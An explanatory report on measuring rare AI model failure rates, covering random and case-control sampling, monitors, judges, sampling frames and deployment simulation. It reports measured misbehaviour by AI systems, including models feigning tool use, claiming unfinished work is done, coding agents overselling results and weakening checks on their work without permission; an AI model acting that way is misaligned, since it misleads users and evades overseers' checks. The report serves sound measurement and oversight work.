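# Estimating how often AI models fail when failures are rare: sampling, review and correction

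## Why rare model failures are hard to count

A failure rate is the share of an AI model's outputs that contain a defined kind of unwanted behaviour. For example, a chatbot may give unsafe advice about suicide, or present as true something that its own reasoning marks as false. The rate is usually very small for the more serious behaviours, which makes it hard to measure. The obvious method is to have people read a random sample of outputs and count the failures, but when failures are rare, nearly all the outputs they read have nothing wrong with them. Epidemiologists had the same difficulty with rare diseases before language models existed, and Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, put rare model behaviour in the same family of problems as the accident rate of commercial aircraft.

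### What a failure rate is for

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. Per 100,000 assistant turns (a turn is one reply), they counted 322.3 with fabricated facts, 35.2 with "calculator hacking" and 3.7 with unsafe help on self-harm. In calculator hacking, the model does sums with its browser tool while behaving as though it had run a search.

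The self-harm figure is about one reply in 27,000, so most users will never see such a reply. But people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, and CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's products had passed a billion active users. At 3.7 failures per 100,000 replies, an operator sending 2.5 billion replies a day would send more than 90,000 failures. This estimate gives a fair idea of the scale, but it is crude because the rate comes from one model and from filtered traffic that excluded enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files.

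Developers need the failure rate mainly for release decisions. OpenAI forecasts a candidate model's failure rates by using it to replay past conversations, and *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that insights from this work have already informed the company's deployment decisions. A score on hard test prompts is a poor substitute because, although it may well show where a model is weak, it doesn't show how many users will encounter the weakness. On OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that earlier models handled badly, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers about self-harm 1.3 percent of the time, about 350 times its rate in ordinary traffic.

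Failure rates also help compare one model version with the next, and within a single release some rates can rise while others fall. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues recorded a rise in hateful content from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 turns and a fall in help with violent wrongdoing from 24.9 to 15.9. Checking whether training against a behaviour worked is harder still, because the developer has to detect a drop in a rate that was already small.

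### Terms, and an invented example

From here on, a failure is an output that meets a written definition of the unwanted behaviour. Prevalence is the share of units in a stated population that contain a failure. The unit may be a turn, a conversation, a user or a view, and a prevalence figure means little unless both the unit and the population are specified.

This report uses the following invented example throughout. A developer has a log of 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 contain a failure, a prevalence of 0.1 percent. The developer also has a monitor, a cheap automated check that gives every conversation a suspicion score. The monitor flags the 10,000 conversations that score above its threshold, and 700 of these contain a failure. The other 300 failures are among the 990,000 unflagged conversations. The developer can afford 2,000 reviews.

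| | Failures | Ordinary conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 989,700 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, is 700 out of 1,000, or 70 percent. Its false positive rate, the share of ordinary conversations it wrongly flags, is 9,300 out of 999,000, or 0.93 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are failures, is 700 out of 10,000, or 7 percent.

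Even with a false positive rate below one percent, 93 percent of the monitor's flags are false alarms, because ordinary conversations outnumber failures by 999 to 1. Precision therefore depends on the prevalence of failures as well as on the monitor. If the log contained only 100 failures and the monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same, its precision would drop to about 0.75 percent.

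In practice the developer knows only the totals for flagged and unflagged conversations in the right-hand column. To fill in the rest, the developer needs verdicts on individual outputs, either from a judge or in the form of reference labels. A judge is a language model that labels sampled outputs as failures or not; Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the judge for all 20 of their categories. A reference label is the most trusted verdict available on an output, usually from expert human reviewers. Judges and reviewers have a sensitivity and a false positive rate, just as monitors do. In the invented example, each of the 2,000 reviews yields a reference label, and we assume for now that the reviewers make no mistakes.

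Counting flags instead of sampling would give a prevalence of 1 percent, ten times too high. Reviewing every flagged conversation would remove the false alarms, but it would take five times the budget and give an estimate of 0.07 percent, which is too low because it misses the 300 unflagged failures. Only about one in 3,300 unflagged conversations contains a failure.

### The cost of a random sample

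A simple random sample, in which every unit has the same chance of selection, avoids both errors. Suppose reviewers read n units from a population with prevalence p and find X failures. Their estimate of p is X/n, which equals p on average even if the monitor is faulty, because the monitor isn't used to calculate it. The drawback is that any single estimate can be far from p.

For a sample that is small beside its population, X follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of X/n (its typical distance from the truth) is √(p(1 − p)/n). What matters for a rare failure is the size of this error relative to p. Dividing by p gives √((1 − p)/(np)), and since 1 − p is almost 1 when p is small, the relative standard error is about

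1/√(np).

Reviewers who read n outputs with failure rate p can expect to find np failures. The relative precision of their estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the number of failures, rather than the number of outputs read. With 100 failures, the relative standard error is 10 percent, and halving it takes 400 failures.

Reviewers must read about 100/p units to find 100 failures. At the prevalence in the invented example, that is 100,000 conversations, or about 1,700 hours of work at a minute each. At GPT-5.4's self-harm rate it is 2.7 million replies, and at one failure in a million it is 100 million. Liu, in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, describes the same problem at YouTube, where human raters look for videos that break the site's rules. The target is a relative error of at most 20 percent, which Liu says requires roughly 100 positive labels (the two figures agree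 if "error" means two standard errors). For the rarer kinds of violation, most uniform samples contain no violating videos.

With 2,000 reviews, the developer in the example can expect to find two failures. The relative standard error is 1/√2, or 71 percent. In about 14 percent of such samples, the reviewers would find no failures, and in about 5 percent they would find five or more and estimate the prevalence at 2.5 times its true value or more. The estimate can also only be a multiple of 0.05 percent, because each failure found adds that much.

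Comparisons are even less reliable, because both estimates have sampling error. Suppose the developer ships a fix that halves the prevalence, and reviews 2,000 random conversations from before the fix and 2,000 from after. The expected counts are two failures before the fix and one after. About 39 percent of the time, the second sample will contain at least as many failures as the first.

Even a large sample can contain too few failures to measure a rate precisely. The biggest relative change that Williams and colleagues report between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is in extremist content, which rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 turns, a factor of 5.6. Their GPT-5.2 sample held about 200,000 conversations, so 0.8 per 100,000 corresponds to only about two failures, compared with about 32 in the larger GPT-5.4 sample. A rough 95 percent interval for the factor runs from about 1.4 to 24, so the rise is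 probably real but its size is very uncertain.

### When reviewers find nothing

If a sample contains no failures, the estimated prevalence is zero, and the formula above gives a standard error of zero too, which wrongly implies that the estimate is certain. The standard approach in medicine is to calculate an upper bound on the prevalence, p. The chance that n random units contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, since any higher prevalence would make a sample with no failures even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

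This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who read of complication rates of zero or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. If the developer's 2,000 reviews find no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on prevalence is 3 in 2,000, or 0.15 percent, which would mean 1,500 failures in the log. The sample is therefore compatible with a prevalence higher than the true one, and also with a prevalence of one in a million. The rule also gives the smallest sample that could support a claim of safety. To show that failures occur in fewer than one output in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 random outputs and find none.

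The rule assumes a random sample, but people apply it to samples that aren't random. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a pattern-matching classifier that looks for unrequested code in a model's answers. Human labels agreed with the classifier on all 60 answers checked, and the paper gives an upper bound of about 5 percent on its error rate. That bound applies to the particular mixture checked, which was 30 answers the classifier had marked positive, 20 it had marked negative and 10 from the unmodified model. The 20 negatives bear most directly on failures the classifier misses, and the bound for them alone is nearer 14 percent.

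The rule of three also assumes that reviewers will notice every failure in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports zero events. Williams and colleagues accounted for missed failures when they searched for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet named. They assumed that they would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 conversations, the lowest prevalence they could rule out was therefore 2.86 per 100,000, compared with 0.43 under the rule of three alone.

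*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises a different objection, that a 95 percent upper bound chosen out of caution can backfire when it is used in further calculations. Suppose the developer checks for 20 kinds of failure and finds none of any kind in 2,000 conversations. Adding up the bounds gives 30,000 failures in the log, which is implausibly high. The paper recommends a Bayesian approach instead, which expresses what was already known about the rate as a prior distribution and carries all the resulting uncertainty forward. For a new model, the natural prior is its predecessor's record, which can be quite informative. When Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's rates by simulation, they did better than assuming no change since GPT-5.2 in only 11 of 20 categories. The same prior would help little with a behaviour that first appears in the new model, as calculator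 hacking did in GPT-5.1.

No formula can make up for having too few failures to count. OpenAI says its method can measure failure rates down to about one in 200,000 messages, a rate at which 700,000 conversations would contain three or four failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10 percent chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of one million.

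### Where the remedies came from

The solution is to sample more heavily where failures are likely and then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. Statisticians worked out most of this before language models existed. Jerzy Neyman's "double sampling" of 1938 takes a cheap measurement on a large sample, sorts the sample into groups by the result, and makes the expensive measurement on only some members of each group. In epidemiology, a case-control study starts with people who are already ill and compares them with people who are not. Liu, Maity and colleagues (2012), in *Design and analysis issues in gene and environment studies*, call it perhaps the most feasible and efficient design for rare diseases. It works less well when the suspected cause is also rare. *An Introduction to Epidemiologic and Statistical Methods Useful in Environmental Epidemiology* works through a study of infant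 asthma and traffic fumes in which only 3 or 4 percent of infants lived near a main road, and which would have needed more than 1,000 cases and at least 3,000 participants. White's two-stage design of 1982 was made for this situation. It first classifies everyone by illness and exposure, then collects the expensive details mainly from the scarce combinations. Psychiatric surveys use the version most similar to the problem of model failures, in which everyone fills in a short screening test and clinicians interview a selection that depends on the scores. Alonzo and Pepe (2003), in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies*, compared ways of estimating prevalence from such data, warned that naive estimates can be biased, and applied their preferred method to depression among adolescents in the Great Smoky Mountain Study.

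## Choosing the conversations to sample from

A failure rate describes a particular population of outputs. In the invented example, the developer fixed that population by using one log of a million conversations. The log is the sampling frame, the list of units from which reviewers can draw a sample. Whoever builds a frame decides what counts as a unit, how much weight each unit gets, which dates to cover and what to leave out. These decisions can make a failure rate several times higher or lower, and a larger sample from the same frame won't show how much they changed it.

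### Turns, conversations and users

Suppose the million conversations in the developer's log are of two lengths:

| | Conversations | Replies in each | Total replies | Conversations with a failure | Failed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 900,000 | 2 | 1,800,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Long | 100,000 | 32 | 3,200,000 | 600 | 2,400 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | 5,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,800 |

The prevalence is 0.1 percent per conversation but 0.056 percent per reply. Long conversations are 13.5 times as likely as short ones to contain a failure, yet each reply in them is only 3.4 times as likely to be one. The two overall rates are related as follows:

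rate per conversation = rate per reply × replies per conversation ÷ failed replies per failing conversation

Here that is 0.056 percent × 5 ÷ 2.8 = 0.1 percent. The 2.8 measures how much failures cluster, and it is needed to convert one rate into the other. Williams and colleagues report rates per 100,000 turns, and their judge labelled only the final reply in each sampled conversation, so it can't be calculated from their data.

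The choice of unit can determine whether a fix appears to work. If a new version of the model still fails once in each of the 1,000 conversations but never repeats the failure, the number of failed replies drops from 2,800 to 1,000. The rate per reply falls by 64 percent, but the rate per conversation doesn't change.

The failure rate per user is different again, because it depends on how failures are spread across users. Suppose a log covers 200,000 users and contains 1,000 failing conversations. If each of those conversations belongs to a different user, 0.5 percent of users have encountered a failure. If they all belong to the same 100 users, the figure is 0.05 percent. The rate per user also grows with the length of the log, because users have more chances to encounter a failure over a longer period.

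Counting each output once makes sense when each has one reader, but some outputs have many. Suppose a model writes 1,000 public answers, two of which contain a failure. One of the two gets 50,000 views and every other answer gets 100. The failure rate is 0.2 percent per answer and 33 percent per view. The rate per view, or exposure-weighted prevalence, is Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if output i is a failure and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is its number of views. A random sample of answers would probably miss the failure with 50,000 views, so reviewers who want to estimate the rate per view should sample views at random, which makes each answer's chance of selection proportional to its views.

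Sampling turns at random has a similar effect, because it favours long conversations. In the table, long conversations make up 10 percent of conversations but 64 percent of replies. This weighting is right for estimating how many bad replies a model sends, but not how many conversations go wrong.

### The time window

Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.2's traffic from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, which includes the winter holidays, and GPT-5.4's from 12 to 26 March 2026. Any difference between the two models' rates therefore reflects both the change of model and changes in what people were asking.

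Such changes can be large. When the team compared weekly rates for the earlier models, the median variation within one model's deployment was greater than the median variation between one deployment and the next. The largest variations, however, were greater between deployments. Some of the weekly variation may come from updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, rather than from users. Still, it would be unwise to attribute to the model a small change such as the rise in violent content from 11.4 to 13.7 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

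Sampling conversations from a long period averages out seasonal swings, but recent conversations are more likely to resemble the traffic a new model will receive. Williams and colleagues used long periods for their forecasts and later concluded that recent data might have worked better.

### What the frame leaves out

Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats, employee traffic, the coding tool Codex, and the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. They say their estimates best represent this filtered traffic.

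An omission does no harm if the missing conversations fail at the same rate as the rest. If a share a of all conversations is missing, the true prevalence is

p = (1 − a) × p(in) + a × p(out),

where p(in) and p(out) are the prevalences inside and outside the frame. The error from ignoring the missing part is a × (p(out) − p(in)). For a rare failure, p(in) is so small that a modest omission can matter a great deal. Suppose the developer's log covers 90 percent of conversations and has a prevalence of 0.1 percent, while the missing 10 percent have a prevalence of 1 percent. The true figure is 0.19 percent, nearly twice the estimate. It is easy to imagine a gap of this kind with Temporary Chats, which people may well choose for subjects they would rather not keep on record, but OpenAI has published no rates for them.

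Sometimes a failure keeps a unit out of the sampling frame. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands. The sessions come from public code repositories whose developers had chosen to log their work. If a developer gives up on the agent's output entirely, the log never reaches the repository, so some of the worst sessions are missing. A language model rated the captured sessions at 73.2 out of 100 for success on average. The share of sessions lost this way is unknown, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if it were 10, 20 or 30 percent of all sessions, and each lost session scored zero, the true average would be 65.9, 58.6 or 51.2.

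The set of conversations available to sample can also change between two measurements. Between the April and September 2026 releases of SWE-chat, the share of agent-written code that survived into the developers' saved changes rose from 44.3 to 59.4 percent. Over the same period, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions using Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85 to 69 percent. The agents may have improved, but the change in the mix of repositories and agents could have produced some or all of the rise.

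### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have any user conversations with that model to sample from. OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, uses conversations with the previous model instead. Williams and colleagues draw user turns uniformly at random from recent traffic. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including the user's message, which they call the prefix. The unreleased model then writes the next reply.

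An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, the team keeps the judge's instructions fixed and forecasts the failure rate from the share of replies the judge labels as failures. After release, the same judge labels real replies from the new model, and the team compares the two rates. Using the same judge for both makes this a fair test of the simulation, but the judge's own mistakes can go unnoticed because they affect both rates.

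The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven of the 20 categories are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine include lying about tools, claiming to have finished work that isn't done, and saying in the reasoning that a conversation is a test. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after release but before looking at the outcomes.

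Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation on a log scale was 0.91. OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of failure are a hundred times as common as others and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

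The simulation did better at predicting direction. In the disallowed-content categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92 percent). OpenAI's Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction in 7. Three of their six misses were in extremism, where the models failed on none of the prompts, so the results showed no direction. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of the large changes.

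It is easier to forecast whether a rate will rise or fall than to forecast the rate itself, because the team simulated both the old model and the new one, and an error common to both simulations cancels out. For harassment, the simulated rate rose from 27.5 per 100,000 for GPT-5 to 38.6 for GPT-5.1, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The forecast correctly predicted an increase, but its rate for GPT-5.1 was little more than half the real one.

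The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming no change since GPT-5.2. The results did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues emphasise the 8, since large changes matter most for a release decision. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in those 11.

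The comparison was also sensitive to a single number. The team first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was and gave a p-value of 0.20. Correcting a separate mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts weakened the evidence for the simulation's advantage over them, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, and the team says this result should no longer count as confirmatory.

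Neither test reveals much about the rarest failures, because of how the team scored the forecasts. For a forecast rate p and K failures in N replies, the score is

−(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N,

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The team averaged this score over categories, and common failures dominate the average. The simulation's disadvantage on fabricated facts, at 322 per 100,000, counted about 700 times as much as its disadvantage on self-harm, at 3.7.

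The largest error was on calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a fall of about 85 percent, but the rate roughly tripled. An error like this could mislead a release decision, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

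### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different conversations, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own traffic. Let F be the original forecast from GPT-5.2's prefixes, S the rate in this second simulation and A the actual rate. Then

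F/A = (F/S) × (S/A).

The model and the replay software are the same in F and S, so F/S measures the effect of using old prefixes. S and A use prefixes from the same deployment, so S/A measures the effect of the replay environment. The two effects can offset each other. For example, if old prefixes halve a rate and the replay environment doubles it, the forecast is right by accident.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the software serving real users, which the team has since addressed.

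Tool responses are harder to reproduce, because they depend on web pages and files that change. A replay also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since the model might do the damage that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, the team had another language model simulate the tools' responses. A third model then tried to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, past tool responses, the code as it stood at the time and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing.

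The error from old prefixes was small, but it was measured across releases within one series of chat models. A model with new tools could attract different users and requests, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that the method would still work after such an abrupt change. The simulation also replaces only one reply, so the earlier replies in each prefix still come from the old model. In early experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

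### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations could be used instead. WildChat holds a million conversations that volunteers shared between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers randomly sampled about 100,000 of them, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in each, and compared failure rates in 19 categories with the rates in real traffic.

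The forecasts were fairly good considering the age of the data. For the misalignment categories, they were off by an average factor of 3.6, or 4.0 when the judge couldn't see the model's reasoning. Across all categories, 95 percent of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, and the correlation with real rates was 0.65. Williams and colleagues ran their own comparison on three models and found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat were also right about which of two models behaved better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

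WildChat was much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks over many steps. These include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 for misalignment, since these six are most of the eight misalignment categories. The two figures probably use different kinds of average, and a few extreme ratios may account for much of the 37. Larger errors in the agentic categories are still to be expected, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent were only a greeting.

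An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to find out whether a conversational failure occurs in closer to one in 1,000 replies or one in 100,000. The estimate wouldn't be precise enough to show whether a fix had halved the rate.

### The same judge in two populations

Two groups of users can produce very different failure rates, even when a judge applies the same definitions to both. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research organisation Transluce, compares about 5,000 SWE-chat sessions with about 3,700 sessions from Transluce's own staff. The judge, Claude Opus 5, followed detailed written instructions to look for overselling, in which an agent leads the user to think its work is more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission.

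| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Overselling was six times as common in the public sessions as in the internal ones, and monitor evasion was about 20 times as common. The severe rates differ even more, though the 0.1 percent figure is based on a handful of sessions. None of the 3,671 internal sessions contained severe monitor evasion, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.08 percent.

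The two populations differ in their users, tasks and working habits, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. Many sessions, for instance, have no review process for an agent to evade. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe monitor-evasion cases, almost half the total, and Transluce suggests that this user's explicit rules for code review gave the agents more rules to break. The rate per session therefore depends heavily on one person's projects. A confidence interval that treats those sessions as independent would be too narrow for any claim about programmers in general.

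SWE-chat is itself an unusual population, because Baumann and colleagues describe its users as early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the tool. Adding Transluce's internal sessions doesn't make the sample more representative. The pooled overselling rate is about 22 percent, which describes neither group and would change if Transluce had included a different number of its own sessions. In its conclusion, Transluce gives 1.9 percent as the rate of severe monitor evasion across all 8,600 transcripts, but that rate applies only to the SWE-chat transcripts. The pooled rate is about 1.1 percent.

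### What better sampling cannot repair

If a frame contains every group but in the wrong proportions, weighting can correct the estimate. A company that knew what share of its coding sessions resembled each of Transluce's two populations could average the two rates, weighted by those shares. Weighting can't help with a group that is missing from the frame, because none of its members can be selected for review.

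A bigger sample doesn't help either. In the earlier example, where the log omits a tenth of conversations and the true prevalence is 0.19 percent, 100,000 random reviews from the log would give a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.12 percent. More reviews would narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

A small sample from the missing group is far more useful. If the developer reviewed 300 random conversations from the missing tenth and found no failures, the rule of three would put the prevalence there below 1 percent, which would keep the overall figure at or below 0.19 percent. If privacy rules forbid even that, the developer can still calculate the overall rate under several assumptions about the missing group, as Baumann and colleagues did for abandoned sessions.

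No sample of past traffic can include uses that don't exist yet. Williams and colleagues note that even sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely would not be enough to find failures that arise from a model's new abilities, if old conversations don't bring them out.

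## Case-control sampling: comparing failures with ordinary outputs

A developer who has found some failures will want to know what they have in common. For example, the model may fail more often when its context, the text it works from, is long. A case-control study tests such ideas by comparing the failures (the cases) with a sample of ordinary outputs (the controls). It can show which features are associated with failure and how strongly, but on its own it can't show how often the model fails.

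The design saves the most work when outcomes are easy to look up but features are hard to measure. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended it to political scientists who study wars. Their data held 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of them at war. Lists of wars are easy to get, but measuring what leaders thought of each other is slow. By keeping every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, researchers could save up to 99 percent of the variable cost of collecting data. For model failures, the design doesn't reduce the work of finding the cases, but it does reduce the work that follows, such as having experts read each conversation closely to record its features.

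### Why the odds ratio survives the selection

Suppose the developer has 200 failures, a random selection from the 1,000 in the log, and draws 800 controls at random from the ordinary conversations. An analyst then records which of them had a long context, meaning over 20,000 words of input. (This is a different split from the long and short conversations in the previous section.)

| | Failures | Controls |
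|---|---|---|
| Long context | 120 | 160 |
| Short context | 80 | 640 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

Failures make up 20 percent of this sample only because the developer chose to draw 800 controls. With 8,000 controls, they would make up 2.4 percent. The sample's failure rate within long contexts also depends on the number of controls. It is 43 percent here (120 of 280) and would be 7 percent with 8,000 controls.

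The odds ratio doesn't depend on the number of controls. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Among failures, the odds of a long context are 120/80, or 1.5. Among controls, they are 160/640, or 0.25. The odds ratio is therefore 1.5/0.25 = 6, and sampling ten times as many controls would still give 6 on average.

To see why, suppose the log contains A failures with long contexts and B with short ones, and C ordinary conversations with long contexts and D with short ones. The developer samples a fraction f of the failures and a fraction g of the ordinary conversations. The expected odds ratio is

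(fA × gD) / (fB × gC) = AD / BC,

so f and g cancel. AD/BC is also the odds of failure in long contexts divided by the odds of failure in short ones, which is the comparison the developer wanted. The cancellation requires f to be the same for failures with long and short contexts, and g to be the same for both kinds of ordinary conversation.

### From the odds ratio to actual risks

To calculate failure rates, the developer needs the prevalence of failures from another source, such as a separate random sample. If the prevalence is 0.1 percent in a log of one million conversations, the log contains 1,000 failures. Based on the case-control sample, an estimated 600 of these failures (60 percent) have long contexts, as do 199,800 (20 percent) of the 999,000 ordinary conversations. The risk of failure is therefore 600 in 200,400 (about 0.3 percent) with a long context and 400 in 799,600 (about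 0.05 percent) with a short one.

If the prevalence estimate is wrong, both risks are wrong by almost the same factor. If the developer knows only that prevalence is between 0.05 and 0.2 percent, the risk in long contexts is between about 0.15 and 0.6 percent, but it is still about six times the risk in short contexts.

The ratio of the two risks is 5.99, nearly the same as the odds ratio, because failures are rare. The two measures differ more when failures are common. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put 2,075 mental-health questions to the open-weight model Llama 3.3. The model left out necessary guidance in 36.2 percent of answers about crisis and suicidality, compared with 11.2 percent of answers on other topics. The risk ratio is 3.2, but the odds ratio is 4.5.

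The rarity of failures also means the developer hardly needs to review the controls. Among 800 conversations drawn at random from the whole log, fewer than one on average would be a failure. King and Zeng call such a group "contaminated controls". Here the contamination changes the expected odds ratio only from 6 to 5.99, which is exactly the risk ratio.

### Several features at once

Failures may depend on context length, topic and the use of tools all at once. Logistic regression estimates the effects together by assuming that

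ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

where p is the chance of failure and the x's are the features. Each slope β is the logarithm of an odds ratio with the other features held fixed. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local Case-Control Sampling*, give a short proof that case-control sampling adds the constant ln(f/g) to the log-odds of every output. If the model is correct, the slopes therefore stay the same and only the intercept, α, shifts.

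King and Zeng remove the shift by subtracting

ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ],

where τ is the prevalence in the population and ȳ is the share of failures in the sample. In the example, τ is 0.001 and ȳ is 0.2, so the correction is ln(999 × 0.25) = 5.52. The uncorrected intercept is the log-odds of failure with a short context in the sample, ln(80/640) = −2.08. Subtracting 5.52 gives −7.60, which corresponds to a risk of 0.05 percent. Adding ln 6 for a long context gives −5.81, or 0.3 percent, as before.

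The alternative is to weight each failure by τ/ȳ and each control by (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ) before fitting. The weights here are 0.005 and 1.249, so a control counts about 250 times as much as a failure. With a single yes-or-no feature, both methods give the same answer. For more complicated models, Wang (2020) proves in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that correcting the intercept is at least as precise as weighting if the model is correct. Weighting is more robust if the model is wrong, and King and Zeng generally prefer it when the prevalence is known, although they warn that the usual standard errors are then severely biased. *Generalized raking and stabilized weights for regression modeling in two-phase samples* (2026) shows that, in a plain case-control study with a correct model, adjusted weights can be as precise as correcting the intercept.

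### The separate bias from having few failures

King and Zeng also correct a bias that has nothing to do with selection and affects random samples too. When a dataset contains few failures, logistic regression tends to make failure look even rarer than it is. Suppose failures tend to have high values of some feature. A handful of failures will probably not include the unusual ones with low values, so the fitted model puts the boundary between failures and ordinary outputs too high. For a simple model with one feature, King and Zeng approximate the bias in the intercept as

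(p̄ − 0.5) / (n p̄(1 − p̄)),

where p̄ is the average failure probability and n is the sample size. For rare failures this is close to −1/(2 × the number of failures). With five failures the bias is about −0.1, which makes the estimated odds about 10 percent too low. With 200 it is negligible.

Converting the estimated log-odds into a probability introduces a second error. An overestimate of the log-odds raises a small probability by more than an equal underestimate lowers it, so the average probability over the plausible log-odds is higher than the probability at the best estimate. King and Zeng's correction raises a small probability by a proportion equal to about half the variance of the estimated log-odds, or about 12 percent if the standard error is 0.5.

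The first bias gets worse as analysts add features. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 events (here, failures) per feature, or up to 50 if the analyst also uses the data to choose the features. With 200 failures, an analyst could therefore use 10 to 20 features chosen in advance, but as few as four if the data were used to choose them from a longer list.

### When the model is wrong

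Correcting the intercept works only if the log-odds really have the form that the model assumes. Fithian and Hastie show how badly it can go wrong with an invented disease. Half the population eats oatmeal, and one person in ten has a family history of the disease. The odds of disease are:

| | No family history | Family history |
|---|---|---|
| No oatmeal | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Oatmeal | 0.00005 | 0.37 |

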